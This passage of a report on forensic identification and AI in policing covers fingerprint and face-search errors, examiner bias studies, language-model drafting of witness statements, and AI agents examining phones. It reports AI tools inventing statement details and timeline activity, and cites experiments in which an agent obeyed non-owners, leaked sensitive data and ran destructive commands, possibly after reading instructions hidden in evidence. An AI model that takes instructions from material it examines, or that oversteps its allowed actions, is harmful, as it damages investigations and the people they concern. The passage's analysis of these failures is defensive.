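The software worked as designed, and the failure occurred when examiners compared the prints. After finding ten similar points, they began to read features of Mayfield's print into the murky parts of the mark. They also relied on tiny details, such as pores and the edges of ridges, none of which matched Daoud's finger. The whole upper left part of the mark did not fit Mayfield. The examiners attributed this to a separate touch, although the ridges flowed consistently across the gap.

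Hiding Mayfield's identity would not have prevented the mistake. The candidate list showed no names, and the first examiner told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that he had known only an FBI number and which finger the print came from. But personal details may have made the error harder to correct. By the time the Spanish police objected, the examiners had learned that Mayfield was a Muslim who had represented a convicted terrorist. One of them admitted that the laboratory might have revisited the identification more sceptically if the print had been matched to someone without those characteristics.

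Some outside experts blamed the mistake on too much faith in the search system. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General was not persuaded, because the same examiner had searched at least seven other marks from the case without declaring a match. It also found no compelling evidence that the second examiner had deferred to the first, partly because the court's independent expert made the same mistake. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the court had appointed the expert to review the FBI's identification, so the expert also knew the expected answer. The expert's agreement suggests that deference to a colleague was not the main problem, but knowing the answer may still have influenced everyone who checked the identification.

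Partly in response to this case, the FBI now requires examiners to finish and document their analysis of a mark before they see any known print, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI’s Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011).

### Arrests after face searches

In the best-known wrongful arrests after face searches, police moved from a candidate to an arrest without finding independent evidence.

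Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. A facial recognition search using a poor still from the shop's camera had returned an old driving licence photograph of him. Police put a photograph of Williams in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor, who had watched the footage but had not seen the theft. The contractor picked Williams, who then spent about 30 hours in custody. The contractor's choice did not corroborate the search, because both relied on Williams's resemblance to the man in the footage. The police nonetheless counted them as two separate pieces of evidence.

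The line-up also failed in the case of Porcha Woodruff, whom Detroit police arrested for robbery and carjacking in 2023. This time the witness was the victim and had seen the offender, but such a witness can still pick out a lookalike that software has found. Police also failed to follow up an obvious discrepancy between Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, and the woman in the footage, who was not visibly pregnant.

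In New Jersey, Nijeer Parks spent ten days in jail in 2019 after a face search linked him to a shoplifting case. He was about 30 miles away when the shoplifting happened. Checking his whereabouts first might have prevented the arrest.

Under a settlement with Williams in 2024, Detroit police may no longer arrest someone solely because of a face search, or because of a line-up that directly follows one. Other forces could sensibly adopt the same rule. Phone location, a payment record or stolen property would count as independent evidence, because none depends on the person's appearance.

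### What rank, scores and background information do to examiners

Examiners in a laboratory study know that nobody will go to prison because of their answers. In *Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science*, Dror, Wertheim and colleagues (2012) avoided this problem by placing test material in the normal workload of 23 fingerprint examiners, who did not know they were in an experiment.

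The full report, *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability* (Dror and Wertheim, 2011), describes how the researchers took 160 marks of medium or low quality and made five versions of the candidate list for each. One version left out the matching print, and the others had it at the top, near the top, near the bottom or at the bottom. Half of the lists had 10 candidates and half had 20. Each examiner received one version of each list and had to reach a conclusion on every candidate, which produced 55,200 comparisons. The main experiment moved only the matching print to set positions rather than shuffling the whole list, although Stewart and Kukucka describe the order as randomised.

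Examiners missed the matching print in 27.4% of the comparisons where they should have identified it. The print's position on the candidate list made no significant difference to the overall miss rate, which was 26.2% at the top and 26.3% at the bottom. But examiners spent longer on the matching print when it came first, and when they worked quickly, they were more likely to miss it lower down. A bureau under pressure to clear cases would therefore be at greater risk of missing matches than the averages suggest.

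False identifications clustered in the first two positions, but there were only 49. In 37 of them, the examiner had declared more than one match on the same list, so these may have been slips with the mouse. The software had also rated the top candidates as most similar to the mark, so the clustering could reflect resemblance as well as rank. Dror and Wertheim rule out resemblance because some of these errors occurred on lists that also contained the matching print, but an examiner can mistake a lookalike for a match even when the real match is further down the list. The experiment gives better evidence that rank affects how examiners divide their time than that it causes false identifications.

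In two further experiments, the researchers changed the range of the scores and shuffled some of the lists without telling the examiners. Changing the scores had little effect. Shuffling raised the odds of missing the matching print by nearly half in one experiment but had no significant effect in the other. The examiners presumably believed that the top candidate was the software's best guess, so the results do not show how they would work with a list they knew was shuffled.

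Stewart and Kukucka tested how 149 US adults compared faces. They recruited participants online and did not require training in face comparison. In one task, participants compared a robber's face with those of three candidates. The researchers randomly assigned the candidates confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. Participants rated each candidate's similarity to the robber from 1 to 7, then chose one or none. A second task replaced the scores with background information. One candidate had convictions for similar crimes, one was in prison at the time of the robbery, and one had served in the US Coast Guard.

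| Randomly assigned label | Average similarity rating | Share of those who chose a candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| Score of 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| Score of 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |
| Convictions for similar crimes | 3.53 | 51.2% |
| In prison at the time | 3.22 | 26.2% |
| Coast Guard service | 3.14 | 22.6% |

The scores changed participants' similarity ratings but not whom they chose. The background information had a smaller effect on the ratings and a large effect on the choices. Everyone in the candidate photographs was presumably innocent, but 74% of participants accused someone in the first task and 57% did in the second.

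We cannot yet conclude that criminal records bias people more than scores do. The task with scores used only White faces, and the task with background information used only Black faces. Most participants were White, and people find it harder to identify faces of another race. Many participants also seem not to have read carefully. Only 21 of the 149 made fewer than two mistakes on a check of six simple statements, and some chose a man who had been in prison during the robbery. Trained examiners may be more cautious, but Stewart and Kukucka see little reason to expect training to make people immune to bias.

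### Choosing what the examiner sees, and when

The safest change is to remove background information from what the examiner sees. Whether a candidate has previous convictions has no bearing on whether two faces or fingerprints match. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes Bill Thompson's reply to the objection that context makes examiners more accurate overall, since someone with a record of burglary is more likely to have committed the burglary under investigation. In his model, the risk of convicting an innocent person can rise markedly if irrelevant information leads examiners to lower their threshold for a match. The record can also be counted twice. If it helps to persuade the examiner, and the prosecutor then presents both the record and the match, the court will give the record too much weight. Hiding the record from the examiner loses nothing, because the investigator can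 still use it when deciding what to do next.

The case for hiding scores is less clear, because a score contains real information about resemblance. A top candidate that scores far above the second deserves more attention than one that is barely ahead. Stewart and Kukucka's participants could not benefit from this information because the scores were random and none of the candidates was the robber. As with other algorithms, a sensible compromise is to reveal the scores only after the examiner has recorded an opinion, which Stewart and Kukucka also suggest.

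Shuffling the list prevents examiners from favouring the top candidate, but it also discards the ranking. Suppose that when a list of 20 includes the matching print, that print is ranked first 95% of the time. An examiner working in rank order will usually reach it on the first comparison, but in a shuffled list it will be tenth or eleventh on average. The examiner may be tired by then, and people miss matches when comparisons are short. Shuffling adds no time on the many lists with no match, because the examiner has to look at every candidate anyway. In 2023 the Dutch national police were considering whether to shuffle lists and remove scores, but Gibb and Riemen called for more research first. Dror and Wertheim also thought it too early to recommend a change. Until there is better evidence, a bureau could keep the ranking and require a recorded conclusion on every candidate, which makes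 it harder to skip the lower ones.

Linear sequential unmasking is the remedy that best fits the Mayfield error. The examiner studies the crime-scene image and records its features before seeing any candidates. For a fingerprint, the examiner marks the minutiae and how certain each one is. For a face, the examiner might note the shape of an ear, a scar, and which areas are too blurred to use. If the examiner adds a feature to the notes after seeing a candidate, a reviewer can ask whether it was really in the image.

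This takes time, and the first analysis can also be wrong. Bécue and Champod report that in some errors with palm marks, a mindset formed during the analysis misled the examiners. A known print can also help an examiner notice a real detail they had overlooked. The procedure should therefore allow later additions but label them as such. The extra time is easiest to justify for poor images, where the candidate can most easily influence what the examiner sees.

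Shortening the list reduces the number of lookalikes, and Stewart and Kukucka cite evidence that longer lists make people less accurate at identifying faces. But the right person may be just below the cutoff. The best length depends on how often the software ranks the right person second, tenth or fiftieth on images like the bureau's own, which the bureau can measure on solved cases. A short list also makes each candidate look more significant than it is. If the right person is not in the database, every candidate is wrong, however short the list.

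A second examiner adds most when working blind, without knowing what the first decided. If two of the Chinese agencies had independently examined the harder of Koehler and Liu's pairs, both would have declared a false match about 8% of the time (0.281 × 0.281). Multiplying the FBI study's average error rate by itself would give one in a million. Blind checking therefore helps a lot, but a pair that misleads one examiner is likely to mislead another. The second examiner should also receive some pairs that do not match. Bécue and Champod cite research in which people mistook non-matching prints for matches more often when non-matches were rare. They will be rare if a colleague has already selected every pair sent for checking.

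The Dutch police combine several of these measures. According to Gibb and Riemen, one examiner launches the search and another reviews the results, seeing the candidates' scores but not their names. If there is a possible match, two more examiners separately analyse the mark before seeing the known print. If they disagree, three others can examine the mark and discuss it, and if they still cannot agree, the most cautious opinion stands. A difficult mark can involve eight examiners. Police often skip the final stage when other fingerprints have already identified the same person, which saves effort but leaves the disagreement about this mark unresolved.

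Another proposal is to add known-innocent people to the list, such as lookalikes who died before the crime. If an examiner picks one, the bureau knows it is an error, which it can almost never know in ordinary casework. Bécue and Champod cite evidence that such line-ups make fingerprint examiners more conservative. This should reduce false identifications but increase missed ones, and examiners already miss true matches far more often than they declare false ones. The FBI study found a false negative rate of 7.5%.

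### Combining the examiner's judgement with the algorithm's

A simple calculation can combine an examiner's and an algorithm's judgements of the same pair of faces. Phillips and colleagues (2018), in *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, gave 20 difficult pairs to several groups, including 57 forensic face examiners. They measured accuracy by the AUC, as the crime-linkage researchers did, where 1 is a perfect score. The median examiner scored 0.93 and the best algorithm 0.96. When the researchers combined one examiner's ratings with that algorithm's scores, the median rose to 1.0, which was better than combining two examiners' ratings.

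The combination worked because people and software tend to make different mistakes. If an examiner leans slightly towards a match but the algorithm scores the faces as very different, the combined score will be low. Two examiners are more likely than an examiner and an algorithm to be misled by the same hairstyle or lighting. The algorithms are now well out of date and the test used only 20 pairs, so the figures are mainly of historical interest, but the reason for combining judgements still holds. Towler and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, found that expert humans and neural networks reached similar accuracy while disagreeing about which faces were alike.

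Results are less encouraging when a person sees the algorithm's answer and then makes the final decision. Carragher and Hancock (2023), in *Simulated automated facial recognition systems as decision-aids in forensic face matching tasks*, ran five experiments in which people compared faces with help from a simulated system that was more than 90% accurate. The help made them more accurate, but still less accurate than the system by itself. They overruled many of its correct answers and often failed to correct its wrong ones.

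These studies support recording the two judgements separately and combining them by a fixed rule. However, all the experiments used pairs of faces that the researchers had chosen, whereas in a search the algorithm has already selected every candidate for its high score. Using the same score again in the final judgement adds little, because a lookalike that scored highly in the search will score highly again. A second algorithm, from another developer and trained on other images, is more likely to distinguish the lookalike from the true match. A laboratory would need to test the combining rule on lookalikes from its own searches, since a rule that works on ordinary pairs may give the algorithm too much weight on these.

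### A single match on a handheld device

On 17 November 2026 the Metropolitan Police began a six-month pilot of face searches on handheld devices. According to Biometric Update's *London Met pilots NEC facial recognition on handheld devices*, 100 trained officers can photograph someone and search the force's custody images. The software returns only the highest-ranked match above a threshold. The officer then assesses the match, which does not establish identity by itself. The Met's policy allows these searches when someone's identity is unknown or reasonably in doubt, and to identify people in custody so that officers can assess risks.

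The officer has some advantages over an examiner working from CCTV. The photograph is recent and taken at close range, and the officer can ask questions or look at documents. But with only one candidate listed, the officer can't see whether the runner-up scored almost as well, and there may be no second examiner to consult.

The reliability of a match depends heavily on whom officers search. Suppose, again using invented figures, that the database holds 5 million images and the false match rate is one in 100 million. Someone who is not in the database would then have about a 5% chance of producing a match. If officers search 1,000 people, of whom 200 are in the database, they will get about 190 correct matches and 39 wrong ones, so about one match in six will be wrong. If only 50 of the 1,000 are in the database, nearly half of the matches will be wrong, even with the same software and threshold.

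The Met will keep an audit log of searches and results. To learn how accurate the matches are, it will also need to record how officers finally established each person's identity, for example from fingerprints at the station. This matters even more because the Met intends to add searches of an "Unsolved Crime Cache" after the pilot. A match with an image from an unsolved crime would suggest that the person in front of the officer committed it, whereas a custody image match suggests only who they are.

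## Using language models and AI agents on case material

A face search returns one or more people, and the officer knows what question it answers, but a language model accepts almost any text and any request. The same program can transcribe an interview, summarise it, turn it into a witness statement and then search a phone for related messages, so a force that approves "use of a language model" has approved four quite different tasks.

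| Use | What the model settles | How a person can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribing or translating | Which words someone said, or what they mean in English | Play the recording, or have a translator read the original |
| Summarising | What matters enough to keep | Trace each sentence to its source, and read the source to find what is missing |
| Drafting a statement or report | The order, wording and emphasis of an account that someone will sign | Compare the draft with the recording and with the memory of the people present |
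| Examining evidence as an agent | Where to look, what to follow up and when to stop | Go through the record of the run, and search separately |

### Transcripts and summaries

Transcription software has to guess at words in a noisy recording, so a transcript may not match what was said. This happened in a Hertfordshire Constabulary pilot that Walley and Glasspoole-Bird (2025) studied for the Open University in *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence to Witness Statement and Report Generation*. An early version of the tool picked up background noise and inserted words that no witness had spoken, including the name "Akhilesh Yadav". It also replaced swearing with asterisks, although a witness statement has to keep the swearing. The developers corrected these faults quickly but traced some later errors to the corrections, which is one reason to retest a tool after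 every change.

An accurate transcript can also mislead. *Conn. officials pause statewide LE usage of AI report-writing software* (Mahony) describes a traffic stop in Utah where a police body camera recorded *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background, and the software wrote a report in which an officer "turned into a frog". That error was easy to spot, but one caused by a television drama about a burglary playing in the next room would be harder to notice.

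The main danger with summaries is omission, because an officer reading one cannot see what has been left out. The Hertfordshire tool instead included too much. It introduced every person the witness had mentioned, such as a new partner with no connection to the offence, and officers had to spend time deleting the irrelevant ones. A summary of 4,000 messages is a reasonable way to choose which conversations to read first, but it cannot support a claim that nobody in those messages mentioned the victim.

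### Witness statements in Hertfordshire

Hertfordshire officers interview some victims of domestic abuse by video when the case is not urgent. In a pilot, a tool called ADA (Anathem Digital Assistant) transcribed the call after it ended and drafted a witness statement in two to three minutes. The officer corrected the draft and agreed a final version with the witness, who signed it. Because the officer reads the model's account before writing one, drafting is at about Level 3 on Swofford and Champod's scale.

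The pilot's error log shows that ADA's inventions were plausible. ADA described one woman as having average height and brown hair when nobody had described her. It wrote that a man had "a known history of violence", which the interview never mentioned. In another draft, it added clear weather and an unobstructed view to a witness's account of seeing two people outside a house. English courts consider these details when a witness claims to have recognised someone, and the model had probably learned that such statements usually contain them.

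Walley and Glasspoole-Bird also compared ADA's drafts with statements officers had written from the same interviews. In one case, the officer wrote that a man knocked the phone out of the witness's hand during an emergency call. In ADA's draft, he took the phone and ended the call. Only the recording could show which was right, and the officer's version may be the wrong one. A lawyer could still put a lot of weight on the difference at trial.

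A statement is also supposed to be in the witness's own words, but ADA wrote "ceased his attempt" where most people would say "stopped", and one officer found the word "insidious" in a draft although the witness had not used it. In a sample of 14 AI drafts and eight officers' statements, the drafts averaged about four grammatical errors and the officers' statements about nine, but the officers' statements were easier to read. Clean grammar is a poor guide to a statement's accuracy, and it may make a hurried reader less suspicious.

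These findings concern version 1 of ADA. A rebuilt version was ready for testing by March 2025, and language models have improved a great deal since, so the number of inventions in the pilot can't be used to predict how many a current tool would produce. Two of the problems would remain even with a perfect model. An audio recording doesn't capture injuries that the officer sees on screen, such as a bruise, so officers had to ask victims to describe their injuries aloud or add the details afterwards. Any rewriting also moves the account away from the witness's own words. A tool could avoid much of this second problem by putting the witness's sentences in chronological order without changing their wording.

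The officers asked for a screen where they could confirm the people, places and times before the tool drafted anything. A wrong date is easier to see in a short list than in a fluent paragraph, and other forces could make the same change.

### Whether drafting saves time

In Hertfordshire, drafting seems to have cost time. Calls that did not lead to a crime investigation took 14 minutes longer with ADA, two on the call and 12 on paperwork. Calls that did lead to one took 54 minutes longer. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird put the average at 18.5 extra minutes per incident. That average hides the more important figure, because only about 11% of calls needed a statement:

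0.11 × 54 + 0.89 × 14 ≈ 18.4 minutes

When a statement mattered, the tool may have added nearly an hour. The force's figures come from the earliest stage of the pilot, when officers were still learning to use ADA, and cover too few incidents for a firm estimate. Some calls may also have been longer because the questioning was more careful.

Better evidence comes from the United States, where Axon sells Draft One, which turns body-camera audio into a police report. The police department in Fort Collins, Colorado, said reports took eight minutes with the software and 23 without it, according to the public broadcaster KQED. But if officers chose when to use it, they may have chosen the simpler incidents. *No Man's Hand* (2024), a randomised trial led by Ian Adams of the University of South Carolina, avoided that problem. It covered 755 reports by 85 patrol officers in a New Hampshire department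 and found no significant effect on writing time. A trial of that size could miss a saving of a minute or two, but it should have detected one close to the 15 minutes reported in Fort Collins.

Police in Anchorage, Alaska, stopped using Draft One after three months. Their deputy chief said that reviewing the drafts took up some of the time saved by generating them, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. In a summary quoted by the American Civil Liberties Union, Adams says the independent research is limited but consistently finds no gain in speed.

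Drafts from newer models need fewer corrections, so these results may now be too pessimistic, but officers still need to compare each draft with the recording. If a force finds large savings, it should check whether its officers are still reading the drafts. In Police1's *AI can write the police report. But who defends it in court?* (2026), Eric Atstupenas, a lawyer who advises police chiefs in Massachusetts, describes how an officer may check the first few reports closely and then, after dozens of good ones, hardly look.

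These tools have benefits besides speed. Hertfordshire officers said they could look at the victim instead of typing, and one with dyslexia reported a "huge" saving of time. Experienced writers gained least, and some took longer to repair a draft than to write their own statement. Yet interviewees agreed that only experienced officers should use ADA, because a novice would not notice if the draft lacked something needed to prove the offence.

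Connecticut's chief prosecutor has stopped police from using AI to draft criminal reports until agencies have tested the software and written rules for it. The state's public defenders had proposed that officers label such reports, attest to every page and keep all the drafts.

### Copilot in the West Midlands and Derbyshire

Police forces in England and Wales can get Copilot, Microsoft's general-purpose assistant, through their national agreement for office software. West Midlands Police used it while preparing the case for barring Maccabi Tel Aviv supporters from a football match at Aston Villa in November 2025. Thorne's *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI in court cases* reports that Copilot referred to disorder at an earlier match that had never taken place. The campaign group Liberty describes the error instead as inaccurate information about violence at a match in Amsterdam.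 A parliamentary inquiry found that the ban had seriously damaged trust in the police. The misuse of Copilot contributed to the chief constable's decision to retire early, according to Police Professional's *Officer under criminal investigation over alleged AI-generated evidence* (2026).

Anyone who looked up the fixture would have found the mistake in a minute. Catching such mistakes doesn't require expertise in AI, only a rule that any fact supplied by a model must be found in another source before it goes into a document.

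Two investigations in Derbyshire concern a different problem. They involve different detectives, according to HuffPost Greece's *Βρετανία*, and the allegations against both are unproven.

In June 2026, Derbyshire Constabulary announced a criminal investigation into whether an officer had used AI to create evidential material, on suspicion of perverting the course of justice. The detective allegedly told a chatbot to prepare victim impact statements and case summaries for prosecutors, to maximise the statements' impact, and to produce material likely to support a charge. Irish Legal News' *England* reports that a number of rape convictions are under review. Prosecutors had brought no charges by late August.

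If the allegations are true, the chatbot did what the detective asked. Accuracy tests would not have revealed the problem, because each sentence might be defensible on its own even though the document as a whole favoured one side. Someone would have to see the prompts to detect this, and a force can show them to a court only if it has kept them.

The police watchdog, the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC, 2026), is investigating the other detective for alleged gross misconduct over claims that the officer used AI to create policy decisions, assess risk and justify decisions, and entered sensitive case data into it. HuffPost Greece, citing the Financial Times, reports that the case concerns decision logs, where detectives record their reasons at each stage and which defence lawyers may later examine. A model asked to justify a decision will produce a good reason whether or not it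 was the officer's own, so a log written that way would lose most of its value as a record of the officer's reasoning.

Derbyshire authorised Copilot in May 2025 for drafting reports and summarising information, on condition that nobody entered operational, sensitive or personal data. Officers could probably not summarise much casework under that condition, and banning the obvious use of a tool makes people more likely to break the rule.

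### The pause of June 2026

Alex Murray, who heads PoliceAI, disclosed the pause in an interview with the Financial Times in early June 2026. Other outlets differ on its scope. IBTimes UK's *UK Police Were Found Using AI in Court Statements* describes an order to forces across England and Wales, but also says that Murray intervened "in some cases", where forces had begun using commercial tools that nobody had fully assessed. Police Professional reports that several forces were told to stop. The narrower version fits better with Murray's own words, "We need to slow it down a bit".

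The pause covers using AI to draft court statements and other documents that go to prosecutors and courts. Murray was especially concerned about using AI to prepare evidence for disclosure to the defence, according to Infobae's *Piden a la policía en Inglaterra y Gales que no use la IA* (2026). The pause does not cover using AI to search CCTV or find child-abuse material. This roughly separates evidence from leads. An officer can check a lead from CCTV software against the footage, but an invented sentence in a signed statement is already evidence.

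In August, the College of Policing's *National training for responsible use of generative AI* (2026) announced an online course on Copilot for all officers and staff. In October, the IOPC warned police chiefs in a letter that officers could unknowingly commit misconduct where policies are unclear or out of date. PoliceAI is developing its own tools to prepare and check case files, with pilots in 2026 and a national rollout planned for 2027. The objection was evidently to unassessed tools and missing safeguards, and police leaders still expect software to draft case papers.

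### An agent's run through a phone

When an agent is used, the model starts to influence the work before there is any text to check. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems from the Forensic Analysis of OpenClaw* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) describes the loop these systems follow. The agent takes in a request, forms a plan, runs a program, reads the result, updates its notes and repeats the process. The paper studies a personal assistant that investigators might find on a suspect's computer, but an agent that examines evidence works in the same way.

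Suppose an analyst gives an agent a copy of the suspect's phone and asks, "Did the owner send indecent images to anyone between January and June, and to whom?" A run might go like this:

1. The agent plans to search for attachments sent from messaging apps. It has now settled what counts as sending, and a link to a shared cloud folder may not count.
2. It chooses a forensic program that reads chat databases and runs it on two apps. A third app, which the program does not support, drops out of the examination.
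3. The program lists 2,300 attachments, and the agent filters them by date and file type. If it has misread the time zone or left out videos, some relevant rows disappear here.
4. It sees that a contact saved as "K" received 14 images in March and opens that conversation. It does not open the conversation with another contact, who received one.
5. It treats K's conversation as a sufficient answer and stops.
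6. It writes, "The owner sent 14 indecent images to K on 3 March." The database shows only that the owner's account sent 14 files. The agent has added who was holding the phone and what the pictures show.

An analyst used to make each of these judgements, but someone who asks the question and reads the answer sees only the last one. If the analyst opened K's conversation, they would confirm that the 14 files exist and could be reassured without learning about the third app or the other contact.

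### How errors add up

Take a simpler chain, in which software processes 1,000 voice messages in five steps. It extracts each message, transcribes it, translates it, classifies it and summarises it. Each step is right 98% of the time, and errors at one step are unrelated to errors at the others. The share of messages with at least one error is

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 1 − 0.904 = 9.6%

That is about 96 messages, from steps that would each look excellent in a supplier's brochure.

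However, errors are usually related. If a bad microphone causes all of them, the same 20 messages may go wrong at every step, so only 2% of messages are affected. If no message goes wrong twice, the figure is 10%. The true figure must lie between these, so 9.6% is close to the worst case for the number of messages affected. Shared causes reduce that number, but they can concentrate the damage. For example, those 20 messages might all come from one person with a strong accent, whose account would then be lost.

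If a reviewer later catches three quarters of the 96 faulty messages, 24 remain. But a reviewer who reads the English summary without playing the recording will not catch a mishearing that makes sense in English. A second model given the same faulty transcript has the same problem. Review can also introduce errors. If the reviewer wrongly changes 5% of the 904 good messages, that creates about 45 new errors, nearly twice the 24 that remained.

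An agent may take 50 steps or more. If each step is 98% accurate, about 64% of 50-step runs would contain at least one error. Fewer runs may end in a wrong answer, because an agent often notices when a command fails and tries another, and many errors do not affect the answer. But unlike errors in separate messages, an error in an agent's run can also affect later steps. For example, one badly chosen search word at the start can hide every relevant conversation for the rest of the run.

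### ChatGPT against human investigators

In *AI Agents vs. Human Investigators*, Sudhakaran and Kshetri (2026) gave ChatGPT five kinds of forensic task and had researchers in their own laboratory examine the same material. The malware task used 20 memory dumps (copies of the contents of a computer's working memory), ten infected and ten clean. ChatGPT's 15-page report flagged several harmless processes as malicious. ChatGPT also named attackers based on forged email headers, accepted a deepfake video as genuine and treated routine night-time maintenance as suspicious.

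Sudhakaran and Kshetri conclude that people working with AI did better than people or AI alone. They say that they quantified the error rates, but they report none for either the software or the people, and they do not say which version of ChatGPT they tested. Most prompts were a single sentence, so the study shows what happens when someone uses a chatbot casually and offers little evidence about an agent built for forensic work. The same laboratory tested people and AI together on the same scenarios, and its researchers may already have known the answers. These results should not count for or against a current model.

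One of its tasks was to build a timeline of a user's activity from an incomplete copy of an Android phone's memory. ChatGPT filled the gaps with invented activity, whereas the human investigator marked them as gaps. A laboratory could easily repeat this test on any agent it is considering by removing a known stretch of data from an old case and checking whether the agent reports the gap.

### Limiting what an agent can do

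Derbyshire's conditions for Copilot depended on officers following them. With an agent, a unit can build many of the limits into the software.

The agent should work on a read-only copy of the evidence and save its notes elsewhere. Hashing the copy before and after the run shows whether it changed. OpenClaw, the assistant that Gruber and Hilgert examined, can run commands inside a sealed environment with a read-only file system and no network connection. Cutting the connection stops an agent from opening a link in a suspect's message and alerting whoever is at the other end. If the model runs on a supplier's servers, however, evidence still leaves the building, because the agent sends part of it with every request.

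A fixed list of permitted actions might allow the agent to search, open, copy and hash files, but not to delete anything, send messages or log in to a cloud account. Police may need separate legal authority for cloud access. The list also limits the harm if the agent mistakes text in the evidence, such as a message on a suspect's phone, for an instruction. Gruber and Hilgert cite laboratory experiments in which OpenClaw obeyed people who were not its owner, disclosed sensitive information and ran destructive commands.

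Every claim in the agent's report should cite the file and the exact location that support it, such as a message number in a named database. Ordinary software can then check that the quoted words appear there, which catches invented content with little effort. A person still has to judge whether the words support the claim. This check cannot detect omissions, so the agent should also have to list every source it did not open or could not read, which in the example would have included the third app.

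OpenClaw can hold a high-risk command until a person approves it. Software designers usually think of deletions and payments as high-risk, but in forensic work the decisions that most need approval narrow the search, and so look harmless. An analyst should approve the plan before the run starts, any decision to leave out a source, and the wording of a finding before it goes to the investigator. Asking for approval only for these is better than asking at every step of a 50-step run, since few people read the fortieth request as carefully as the first.

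The unit should decide when a search is finished, rather than leaving that to the agent. It can set a stop condition beforehand, for example that the agent has searched every source on the approved list or recorded why it could not. The agent also needs a limit on time or steps, and a run that reaches the limit should be marked as incomplete.

Finally, the unit can run the same question several times. The agent may open different conversations each time, and the analyst can use those differences to decide where to look. If each run has a 30% chance of missing a conversation, and the misses are unrelated, three runs will all miss it only 2.7% of the time. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence than it seems, because even after ten identical answers, the chance that the next run gives a different one could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. An agent that does not know that "tickets" means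 drugs will also miss the dealer every time. Rewording the question between runs helps a little, but a search by someone who knows the slang helps more.

The unit has to keep every run, including those in which the agent found nothing. Otherwise an analyst could repeat the question until the agent gave the answer the investigator wanted, and put only that answer in the file.

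## Making human review catch the machine's errors

Most of the safeguards described so far rely on a person noticing that the machine is wrong. In June 2026 the PROBabLE Futures project gave reasons to doubt that people will notice. According to Northumbria University, which led the project, the "human in the loop" often exists in name only, so it reassures people without protecting anyone. The project also warned that as a tool approaches perfect accuracy, people may stop checking its output and miss its rare errors.

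The project's evidence comes from interviews Lawal and colleagues held with people in policing, prosecution, the Bar, government, oversight bodies and technology companies. Interviews can show that reviewers lack the time or authority to reject an output, because the people involved know this first-hand. But reviewers don't know about the errors they miss, so interviews can't show how many there are. The finding that review is often nominal is therefore better supported than the one about near-perfect tools, which is closer to a prediction.

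Field observations also suggest that human review can be nominal. Taipei Times' *Being deferential to artificial intelligence carries risks of unintended consequences* (2022) describes how the sociologist Pete Fussey accompanied Metropolitan Police officers on six deployments of live facial recognition. Only eight of the system's 42 matches were correct, yet officers mostly assumed that it was right. Fussey remembered people saying that if they weren't sure, they should assume a match. The software, from 2018 and 2019, is long out of date, but officers could apply the same rule of thumb to newer systems.

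Adding more people doesn't help if each assumes that someone else has checked. Karanasios (2026) reports in *Will AI tools make better police officers?* that Copilot's output for West Midlands Police included a football match that never took place, and that senior officers repeated the claim in safety advisory meetings and in oral evidence to MPs.

### Trusting a machine too much or too little

Reviewers may accept the machine's wrong outputs (automation bias) or reject its right ones (algorithm aversion). The first problem calls for less reliance on the machine and the second for more, so a unit needs to know which one it has.

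*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports the best-known experiments on aversion, five studies with more than 2,300 participants in all. In one, 361 people played an admissions officer and predicted how well real business students had done, using details from their applications. A statistical model made predictions from the same details. Before the main task, some participants saw 15 of the model's predictions alongside the true results, some made 15 predictions themselves and learned the results, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine a cash bonus.

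The model beat the human forecasters in all five experiments, but participants who had seen it at work were less likely to choose it. It still made visible mistakes, and people lost confidence in it faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

Swofford and Champod cite work by Logg and colleagues suggesting that people are not generally averse to algorithms, particularly before they learn how accurate one is. In a study by Lyell and colleagues, prescribing errors rose by 56.9% when software wrongly advised against a drug.

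Feedback may explain much of the difference. Dietvorst's participants learned the right answer after every practice prediction, whereas a forensic reviewer seldom learns it. A reviewer could therefore trust a poor tool for years and then abandon a good one after a single publicized error.

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2020) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its output even slightly. But a reviewer who is willing to use an algorithm may still use it badly, for example by changing correct answers.

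### Judging before or after seeing the answer

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested whether it matters if a reviewer sees the machine's answer before or after judging a case. The study gave 150 members of the Spanish public three criminal cases, each with seven witness statements that pointed towards guilt or innocence. A fictitious AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low. Its ratings matched the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. About half the participants judged each case before seeing the rating, and the rest judged it afterwards. All of them also had to confirm or change the rating.

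| Share of participants who were right | Judged first | Saw the AI's rating first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement, in the case the AI got wrong | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| Own judgement, in both cases the AI got right | 35.1% | 63.2% |
| Decision to confirm or change the AI's wrong rating | 43.2% | 34.2% |

People who judged before seeing the AI's answer did much better on the case it got wrong and much worse on the cases it got right. A tool worth using is right far more often than wrong, so showing its answer first could well raise reviewers' average accuracy. But that improvement would come from copying correct answers the unit already has, and a reviewer adds accuracy only on the items the machine gets wrong.

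Participants who judged first lost most of that benefit once they saw the wrong rating. Their accuracy fell from 66.2% to 43.2%, which was not significantly better than the 34.2% accuracy of participants who saw the rating first. A laboratory that lets examiners revise their opinions should therefore use the original opinion to check the machine, and send any difference between that opinion and the machine's result to somebody else.

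Only 25 of the 150 participants adopted the wrong rating, while 58 gave the right answer and 67 chose a "medium" probability of guilt. The forensic equivalent of "medium" is "inconclusive", so a unit that counted only false matches would miss most of this effect.

A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, removed the more ambiguous statements, but the order still mattered. When the witnesses pointed to innocence and the AI to guilt, people who judged before seeing the AI's rating put the probability of guilt at 18 out of 100 on average, compared with 28 for those who saw the rating first.

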